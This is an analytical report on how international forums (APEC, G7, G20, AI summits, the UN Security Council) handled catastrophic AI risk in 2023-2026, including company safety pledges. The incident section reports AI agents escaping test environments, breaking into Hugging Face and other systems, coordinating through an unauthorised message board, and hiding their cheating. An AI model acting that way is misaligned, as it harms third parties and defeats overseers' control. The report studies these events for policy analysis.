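In 2026, China had a good opportunity to put language on human control into a text that the United States would also adopt. It chaired Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes China, the United States, Russia, Japan and Taiwan. APEC works by consensus, and its texts are not binding.

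China proposed a statement on the digital economy and AI at the last meeting of senior officials before the APEC leaders' summit in Shenzhen, according to El Balad's *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026). It called for spreading the use of AI for people's well-being while addressing widening digital divides and the risks of unsafe development. Chen Xu, who chaired the officials' meetings for China, said the next day that members had reached "an important consensus", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

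According to Taiwan's delegation, APEC members were still arguing two days before the summit ended over what to call the technology, with terms such as "AI" and "SI" in dispute. The delegation told reporters that this was not simply a contest between China and the United States, and that APEC negotiates to the last minute every year. 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), which reports these remarks, also cites a Reuters source who said that China itself had decided to call the result an "Outlook" instead of the usual declaration.

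On 19 November the leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which encouraged members to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes", as quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*. On AI governance, the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its existing AI initiative. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports this with some disappointment, since observers had expected China to press for regulation. The leaders also adopted a separate text on technology. Its title, as given in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), uses neither of the disputed terms.

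The Outlook rates as general, and so do the discussions officials are known to have had. Malicious misuse could include causing a pandemic, but alongside scams and data breaches it plainly refers to crime. American resistance may have weakened the outcome, but China's proposal was itself general, even though China controlled the agenda and had stronger language of its own available. In this forum of 21 members, China asked for wide use of AI with fewer accidents, roughly what India and France had asked for as hosts of the AI summits.

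### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments agreed to discuss more with each other than either asked larger forums to take up. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published the terms, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "SI" and the Chinese text uses "AI".

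Before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the talks covered cyberattacks by non-state groups and agents behaving in uncontrolled ways, which is a form of loss of control. However, Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would trigger it. This makes the case hard to code. The discussion rates as "acted on" because officials were designing a procedure with uncontrolled agents in mind. The agreed text rates as general because it mentions only "risks" and "incidents". A lenient coder who gave weight to Bessent's explanation would put both at the top step.

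VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says anything involving nuclear command should reach the two leaders quickly. A hospital shutdown falls short of catastrophe as defined here, so the channel's relevance to catastrophic risk will depend on the threshold.

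Progress since September has been slow. In November, Bessent said the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A few days later the channel was still not running, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA.

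Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, alongside the APEC summit. China's foreign ministry said they had raised the subject of keeping AI systems "under human control", according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would start.

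Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Each side believes it can win the race, and each new American restriction on chips gives Beijing a reason to hold something back. In November, Trump went further than McGuire had expected, though only in a remark.

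### What Washington objects to

The United States has objected to more than binding global rules. Hardly any of these texts from recent years are binding, yet it voted against the Scientific Panel, which is not allowed to recommend policy. It also reportedly wanted existential risk left out of the voluntary Paris statement.

The United States is willing to discuss severe danger. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system for verification. A day later his adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The two speeches suggest that Washington will talk about weapons and dangerous systems if it chooses the partners and the talks create no standing institution. The dialogue with China meets both conditions, as does the network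 of testing institutes, where American officials have kept working under a new name.

American consent has not been enough to get catastrophic risk into a text, and its absence has not made one stronger:

| Text | What the United States did | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Acted on |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Acted on |
| G20 declaration, Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Joined the consensus | General |
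| Paris statement, 2025 | Did not sign | General |
| G20 declaration, Johannesburg, 2025 | Stayed away | General |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | General |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, 2026 | Joined the consensus | General |

The two strong texts date from Biden's presidency, as the explanation predicts. But Italy in the G7, Brazil in the G20, France in Paris and South Africa in Johannesburg produced general texts when the United States was willing to go along, was absent or could not stop them. China's record is similar. It signed at Bletchley, and the governments in Seoul went further without its signature.

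The explanation could still hold if hosts anticipate American objections even when the Americans are absent, because a text that the leading AI power does not back is not worth fighting for. This may well be true of Paris. It is less convincing for Johannesburg, where the other countries had already defied Washington by adopting any declaration.

American and Chinese preferences affect each type of forum differently. The United States is likely to oppose any new UN body, whatever its subject, but a majority can outvote it. The main obstacle at the UN is that most members have other priorities. A summit with an opt-in declaration has better prospects than the last two summits suggest. Nobody since Seoul has offered Trump's government a voluntary text that names biological weapons or loss of control and creates no institution, so it is unknown whether it would sign one. The G7 already has such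 a text in the Hiroshima code and needs a chair who wants to return to it. Talks between the two governments can go furthest in substance, but the other 191 UN members would learn the results only afterwards, and a dispute over chips or Taiwan could end the talks.

China objects to exclusive groups, though it has joined the smallest of them. It will probably sign a text with a sentence on human control wherever the United States does, as it did at Bletchley, but nothing in its year at APEC suggests that it will work hard to get one adopted.

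Trump made his remark about guardrails less than four weeks before the Miami summit, where he and Xi expect to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump will chair the summit, which China will attend. If the two powers do set the limits, and if Trump meant what he said, the summit's declaration should contain stronger language on AI risk than the ministers agreed in September.

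## The presence of frontier AI companies

The United States and China are influential in talks on AI largely because most frontier companies are based there. The heads of some of these companies now take part in the talks too. In June 2026, several of them had lunch with the leaders of the G7, and that September two of them briefed the UN Security Council. If the companies' presence makes a difference, forums that include them should treat catastrophic AI risk differently from forums that don't.

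### Based in a member state or seated at the table

A frontier company can be present in a forum because it is based in a member state, or because its executives attend the meetings. Every frontier company's home government is a member of the UN General Assembly, but diplomats write the Assembly's resolutions on AI.

A government with a frontier company on its territory stands to lose jobs if the company leaves, but it can question the company's engineers and regulate its products. In their 2024 Seoul safety pledges, companies also agreed to take advice on risk thresholds from their "home governments" where appropriate, and to give those governments details they would not publish. Most UN members have no such company and see only what the companies publish.

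The location of frontier AI companies cannot explain why a forum's language changes, because that location hardly changes. The United States, for example, had the same leading companies under Biden and Trump. The presence of a company may help explain what a host wants, but this depends on the company. Britain has Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. France has Mistral, whose leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute judges companies strictly, as a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks and organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

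### Knowledge, pledges and investment

Companies could affect a forum's coverage in three ways. The first is by sharing what they know about a new system's abilities, which they learn before anyone outside does. The UN's Panel cited Anthropic's Mythos model for finding software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could also write working attacks on such flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. No foreign ministry could have discovered this alone. An executive who tells ministers about such results gives them a reason to name severe risks.

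This only works if companies share what they know. At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a *Politico* report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's safety institute that access by late April 2024.

Companies can also make pledges, which a chief executive can agree to in an afternoon, without the months that thirty governments may need to agree on a paragraph. This lets a host announce a result even if the governments present agree on very little. If the pledges address catastrophic risk, the forum's coverage of it should increase.

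Investment should have the opposite effect, because a host who wants data centres has a reason to talk about growth and not to dwell on the dangers of the investors' products. France and India both used their summits to announce large investments in AI. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) describes President Macron courting technology leaders to make France a centre for AI. He persuaded Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, to set up data centres.

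The claim that companies matter therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies what they brought to a particular meeting.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them:

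- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from Canada: Cohere
- from France: Mistral AI
- from South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- from the United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- from China: Zhipu.ai

Four more signed later: the American firms Magic and Nvidia, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI.

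AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which contains eight commitments. Companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company would publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris.

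The text lets each company set its own limit. Companies may change their approach later if they publish their reasons, and the text does not provide for anyone to check on them.

Some signatories had other dangers in mind. In the government's press release, Aidan Gomez of Cohere was encouraged that attention had turned since Bletchley to "the most pressing concerns", including disinformation, data security and bias. He wanted companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems, implicitly giving catastrophic risks lower priority.

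The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that companies can influence what governments write. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The day after the companies signed, ministers in Seoul agreed to identify their own severe-risk thresholds. An idea that companies had developed for internal use became government policy within about eight months.

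But the companies had been asked for their pledges. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because the pledges would count for less without them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time.

### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. He described the signatories as "leading frontier AI companies" and Indian innovators, including Sarvam and Soket (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*). Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta posed for a photograph with Prime Minister Modi (Daily Excelsior, *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces ‘New Delhi Frontier AI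 Commitments’*, 2026). Their presence at the summit does not prove that each of their companies signed.

In the first of two pledges, companies agreed to share what they learn about how people use AI, in a form that LatestLY quotes the minister as calling "anonymised and aggregated insights". Governments can use this information for policy on jobs and other matters, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). In the second, companies agreed to work on evaluations in more languages and local settings.

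| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by | Britain and South Korea | India |
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | Leading frontier companies and Indian firms |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI, and how well it works in different languages and settings |
| Main duties | Assess risks, set thresholds, publish a framework, hold back a model that is too dangerous | Share data on usage, improve evaluations |
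| Rating of the pledges alone | Acted on | General |

The last row is for comparison only. Companies made these pledges, so they do not alter the rating of either government declaration.

Fortune (2026) called the New Delhi pledges "a pair of safety commitments". That description fits the second pledge, on testing models in different languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Tamil. But the minister presented the initiative as a way to balance innovation "with equity and real-world impact", and did not describe the tests as a search for dangerous capabilities. The first pledge concerns data on how people use AI, which would help a labour ministry but would probably miss a single user trying to make a pathogen.

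### What became of the Seoul pledges

Companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. As of December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed them in mid-2026.

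*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure what companies promise on paper, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

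Two of the weaknesses are directly relevant to catastrophic risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although setting such thresholds was the central promise in Seoul. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

Companies have since withdrawn part of what they promised. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their methods, but its promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold contains no exception for competition. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure their risks against one another's could lower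 their standards together.

Much of the follow-up has relied on what companies report about themselves. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that xAI had implemented most of its framework, based on the company's survey answers. In its next index, in July 2026, the institute gave xAI an F overall and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

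The frameworks have lasted better in law than in the summit series. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. At the Paris summit, governments only noted the Seoul pledges, and non-profits took on checking them.

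### Lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, Macron hosted a working lunch for government leaders and company heads. The G7 had never held such a session with AI executives, as Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended, along with Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the software firm Salesforce. Smaller companies came from the other G7 countries and India, including Mistral, Cohere, Sakana AI from Japan, Black Forest Labs from Germany and Sarvam. Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce.

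The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). But the other leaders urgently wanted to know whether they could rely on American AI at all. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide.

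The lunch was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported some of the remarks. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told the leaders. He proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide expert analysis of capabilities and risks. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States, and Amodei urged the democracies not to "splinter".

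Before the meeting, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed cyber and biological risks among the topics, according to Exame. *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that he spoke to reporters afterwards about standards, children's safety online and access to the technology. The discussion rates as "named" because of the biological risks. A strict coder would choose "general", since the evidence for that topic is Lehane's preview of the meeting.

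G7 leaders adopted nine texts at Évian, none of them mainly about AI. The relevant paragraph is in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Citing the rapid progress of frontier models, leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and "potential risks" of AI with regulators, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph doesn't mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, so it rates as general.

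The lunch can hardly have influenced this wording, because leaders issued the statement the same day and their officials had worked on the texts for months. Its effects are easier to see in what leaders planned next, which dealt with access at least as much as with danger. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), the French president described a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security. He expected ministers to finalise the work in September. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

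G7 digital ministers had gone further nineteen days before the lunch, when their *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". That wording is enough to count as "named". It also shows that Trump's government will accept such language in a voluntary text, which its conduct at the summits had left in doubt. Business groups advised the ministers, but the famous executives were not yet taking part.

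### Who chooses the subject?

| Meeting | Companies' part in it | Adopted by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Joined the session on testing | Acted on |
| Seoul, 2024 | Pledged to set risk thresholds | Acted on |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Pledged to share usage data and improve evaluations | General |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | Advised through business groups | Named |
| G7 leaders, June 2026 | Had lunch with the leaders | General |

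The prominence of a forum's guests does not predict whether it will address catastrophic risk. New Delhi is the clearest example, because the heads of the leading companies attended but the declaration did not mention frontier AI. The ITU's new commission also has chief executives among its members, and it made connecting people who are offline its priority.

Hosts usually seem to choose the subject first and then invite companies that suit it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reports that Macron's office issued the guest list for Évian. The list included a company from every G7 country, which accommodated the European wish to depend less on American suppliers. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw presented the pledges made in New Delhi as part of a strategy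 of "democratisation, scale, and sovereignty". The frontier companies promised to share usage data at the summit India hosted, whereas they had promised thresholds at the one Britain co-hosted.

Executives have had little success changing a forum's subject once the host has chosen it. Amodei attended the Paris summit and called it a missed opportunity in a statement the same week. One of his objections was that it had paid too little attention to the security risks of advanced AI, but the French text did not change.

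Companies may have more influence before a forum's agenda is set. On 24 May 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. According to the government's account, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later, Sunak announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park. He may already have been planning it, and others were giving him similar warnings that spring. Still, the timing is consistent with companies having helped to choose the subject. No similar meeting since then is known to have led a host to focus on severe risk.

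### Why companies warn of catastrophe

Companies rarely tell governments that their own products might kill large numbers of people, and sceptics suspect a commercial motive when AI companies do so. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Compulsory tests and licences would take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. That autumn, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models.

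Others suspect that companies want to avoid laws altogether. If they warn of the danger and offer voluntary pledges, they look responsible, and governments may decide that legislation can wait. Reporter.gr's *Οι «άρχοντες» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στη Σύνοδο των G7*, a Greek news report, suggested that companies at Évian wanted to shape the debate before governments adopted stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute found that the public assurances of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

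These two suspicions are in tension, because one is that companies seek strict rules and the other is that they avoid rules. A company might want rules just strict enough to hinder newcomers. But a theory that fits lobbying for regulation, against it and everything in between is very hard to refute.

One reason to take the warnings at face value is that Altman gave his before he had an AI company to protect. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Scientists with no stake in these companies, including members of the UN's Scientific Panel, have reached similar conclusions. Warnings can also lose companies money. Companies have restricted some of their most capable models, which reduces their sales, and the suspension of Anthropic's models shows what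 a government may do once it believes a product is dangerous.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that two of the three main companies at Évian were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their executives had a financial interest in presenting the technology as powerful, and they may also have believed what they said. Lehane made the commercial interest plain when he said that common standards would help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", which OpenAI sells.

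The companies' position on a pause is just as hard to interpret. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A company would set these conditions if it believed in the danger but distrusted its rivals, since stopping alone would give them the lead, but also if it never meant to stop. Outside inspectors could help to distinguish these motives, but in the Seoul commitments companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

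## Incidents and public warnings as triggers

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, a little over two months after agents built by Altman's company, OpenAI, broke into another AI firm's systems. A common view is that governments will take catastrophic AI risk seriously only after something goes visibly wrong. If so, coverage of the risk should rise soon after an incident or a prominent warning in every forum whose members hear the news, then fall as attention fades.

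### How an event opens an agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why some subjects reach a government's agenda and others do not. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of one another. Engineers may know for years that a bridge is weak, and a plan to replace it may exist, while no minister cares. A subject reaches the agenda when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, because the news fades, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or the people in office change. Kingdon therefore gave much of the credit to people who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

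In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open these windows. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so nobody can prepare a reassuring account first. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and by August 1990 the US Congress had passed an oil-pollution law after arguing about one for more than a decade. Birkland also found that earthquakes did more to change policy than hurricanes, because organised seismologists and engineers pushed for changes after each earthquake and no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

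The Security Council has reacted this way. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, all fifteen members voted for resolution 1373, which obliged every state to suppress the financing of terrorism. The proposal was ready because much of its content came from a 1999 treaty, and the Council's most powerful member wanted it. If AI incidents work the same way, they should change what is discussed in almost every forum, but change the texts forums adopt only where a government has wording ready and nobody is able and willing to block it.

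### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026, days after the Global Dialogue met in Geneva, OpenAI agents escaped from the company's closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, Stanciuc reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

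Other disclosures followed. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software components. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during similar tests. On 23 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* identifies the site as a portal for health-insurance statistics.

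These events fit Birkland's definition only partly. The July breach was sudden and new, and it suggested that worse could happen. But nobody died, and the affected group was a technology company and its users. The public also learned of several cases weeks or months after the companies did. None of the incidents was close to a catastrophe as defined here, although agents that leave their test environment and attack a third party's servers are a small example of systems acting outside human direction.

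Public warnings increased in September. Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*, a Vietnamese preview of the Council meeting, describes several of them. Amodei called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, and thought AI might be able to coordinate armies of agents doing terrible things across the internet within six to twelve months. On 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and developers about "unprecedented risks" and asked them to draw up a plan for governing advanced models. Days before the General Assembly opened its annual debate, António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The UN's Scientific Panel concluded in a brief on the July breach that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under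 control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026).

Governments disagreed about the danger. On the day of Türk's letter, Donald Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity a hoax. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just published an article in which he treated advanced AI as a danger to political stability and cited American models as examples of new threats to cybersecurity. China's foreign ministry responded to calls by Amodei and others for tighter limits on chip sales by saying that talk of threats made cooperation on AI harder.

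### What the Security Council can and cannot decide

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Under Article 27 of the Charter, every decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto any decision that isn't procedural by voting against it. Members treat putting an item on the agenda as procedural.

In September 2006 ten members of the UN Security Council voted to put Myanmar on its agenda. China, Russia and two others objected, but the veto does not apply to agenda votes. Four months later nine members supported a draft resolution on Myanmar, and China and Russia vetoed it.

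The UN Security Council has discussed AI without a procedural fight, under the standing agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough to cover almost any subject. The transcript of the September 2025 meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), shows the chair declaring the agenda adopted and moving on.

The presidency of the Council rotates every month in English alphabetical order, and most presidents use it to hold a meeting on a subject of their choice. They circulate a concept note and propose the speakers, which gives them a lot of control over the meeting but not over any text the Council adopts. Apart from resolutions, the Council's main form of text is the presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all fifteen members.

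Even a passing reference to technology can be hard to agree on. On 11 September 2026, Security Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about which groups to name and about new wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

A president of the Security Council can raise loss of control of AI without anyone's permission, but a single permanent member can veto a resolution on it. Underdal's law therefore applies fully to the Council's resolutions but hardly at all to its discussions. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a separate agenda item or a subsidiary body for AI.

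### Three meetings before the breach

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired it, that China's representative said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and that the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. The briefers were Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A CNN headline listed by WNU Editor (2023), in *UN Security Council Meets For The First Time*, attributes the phrase "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" to Guterres. Zeng told members that AI posed a risk of human extinction. The discussion rates as "named", and the meeting produced no text.

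That meeting followed the release of ChatGPT, the open letter of March 2023 and the statement on extinction risk that May. No AI incident prompted it, so public warnings alone were enough to bring the subject to the Council under a government that already cared about it.

Interest then moved elsewhere. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised a meeting on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. It was an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that members can hold without a Council decision.

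The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* quotes him on new medicines and better disaster forecasts, and then on cyberattacks that are "more destructive, harder to trace" and surveillance of journalists. The briefers besides Guterres were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, a prominent critic of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The discussion rates as general. Guterres said that nobody should leave the fate of humanity to an algorithm, which a generous coder could rate as "named", but he was talking about decisions in war.

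South Korea made an open debate on AI the main event of its UN Security Council presidency in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate, a format in which governments outside the Council can also speak. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the concept note asked how states could use AI for peace, how the Council could help ensure responsible use, and what the most immediate risks of misuse were. None of these questions was about systems escaping control.

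Yoshua Bengio raised catastrophic risk anyway, telling members by video that AI might one day "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk". He said they should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also warned about biological and chemical weapons and about the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. The other academic briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, spoke about smaller models, neglected languages and wider access.

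Governments' replies varied widely. In the United Nations' official summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, Lee compares AI to a tiger cub that might become a predator and devour us, or a beloved companion. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism, Algeria's minister gave figures for Africa's tiny share of data storage, and Pakistan's defence minister described autonomous munitions in his country's recent conflict with India. The American representative called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation and a danger to progress. The discussion is rated "named", mainly because of Bengio.

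Security Council members again adopted nothing, but on 31 December 2025, in the last hours of its term, Slovenia started a joint statement that France, Denmark and Greece joined. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the four promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work and took no position on who should govern AI. The statement, which rates as general, resembles an opt-in declaration because the other eleven members did not join and could not block it.

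### The September 2026 meeting

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd, during the General Assembly's busiest week. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Council. Security Council Report, as cited by Stanciuc, called this the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

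That description needs some care, since newspapers had already called the 2023 meeting the first on the risks of AI. France's meeting differed in its theme, which was the danger from the most advanced models. Earlier presidents had asked about benefits and risks in general, or about armed conflict, and only the briefers had raised the possibility of catastrophe.

Bengio listed much the same three threats as a year before, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In 2025 he had described what future systems might do, but now he could describe agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He said these acts would be crimes if a person had committed them. He asked governments to agree on how to define and report AI incidents, and called for licensing of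 frontier AI.

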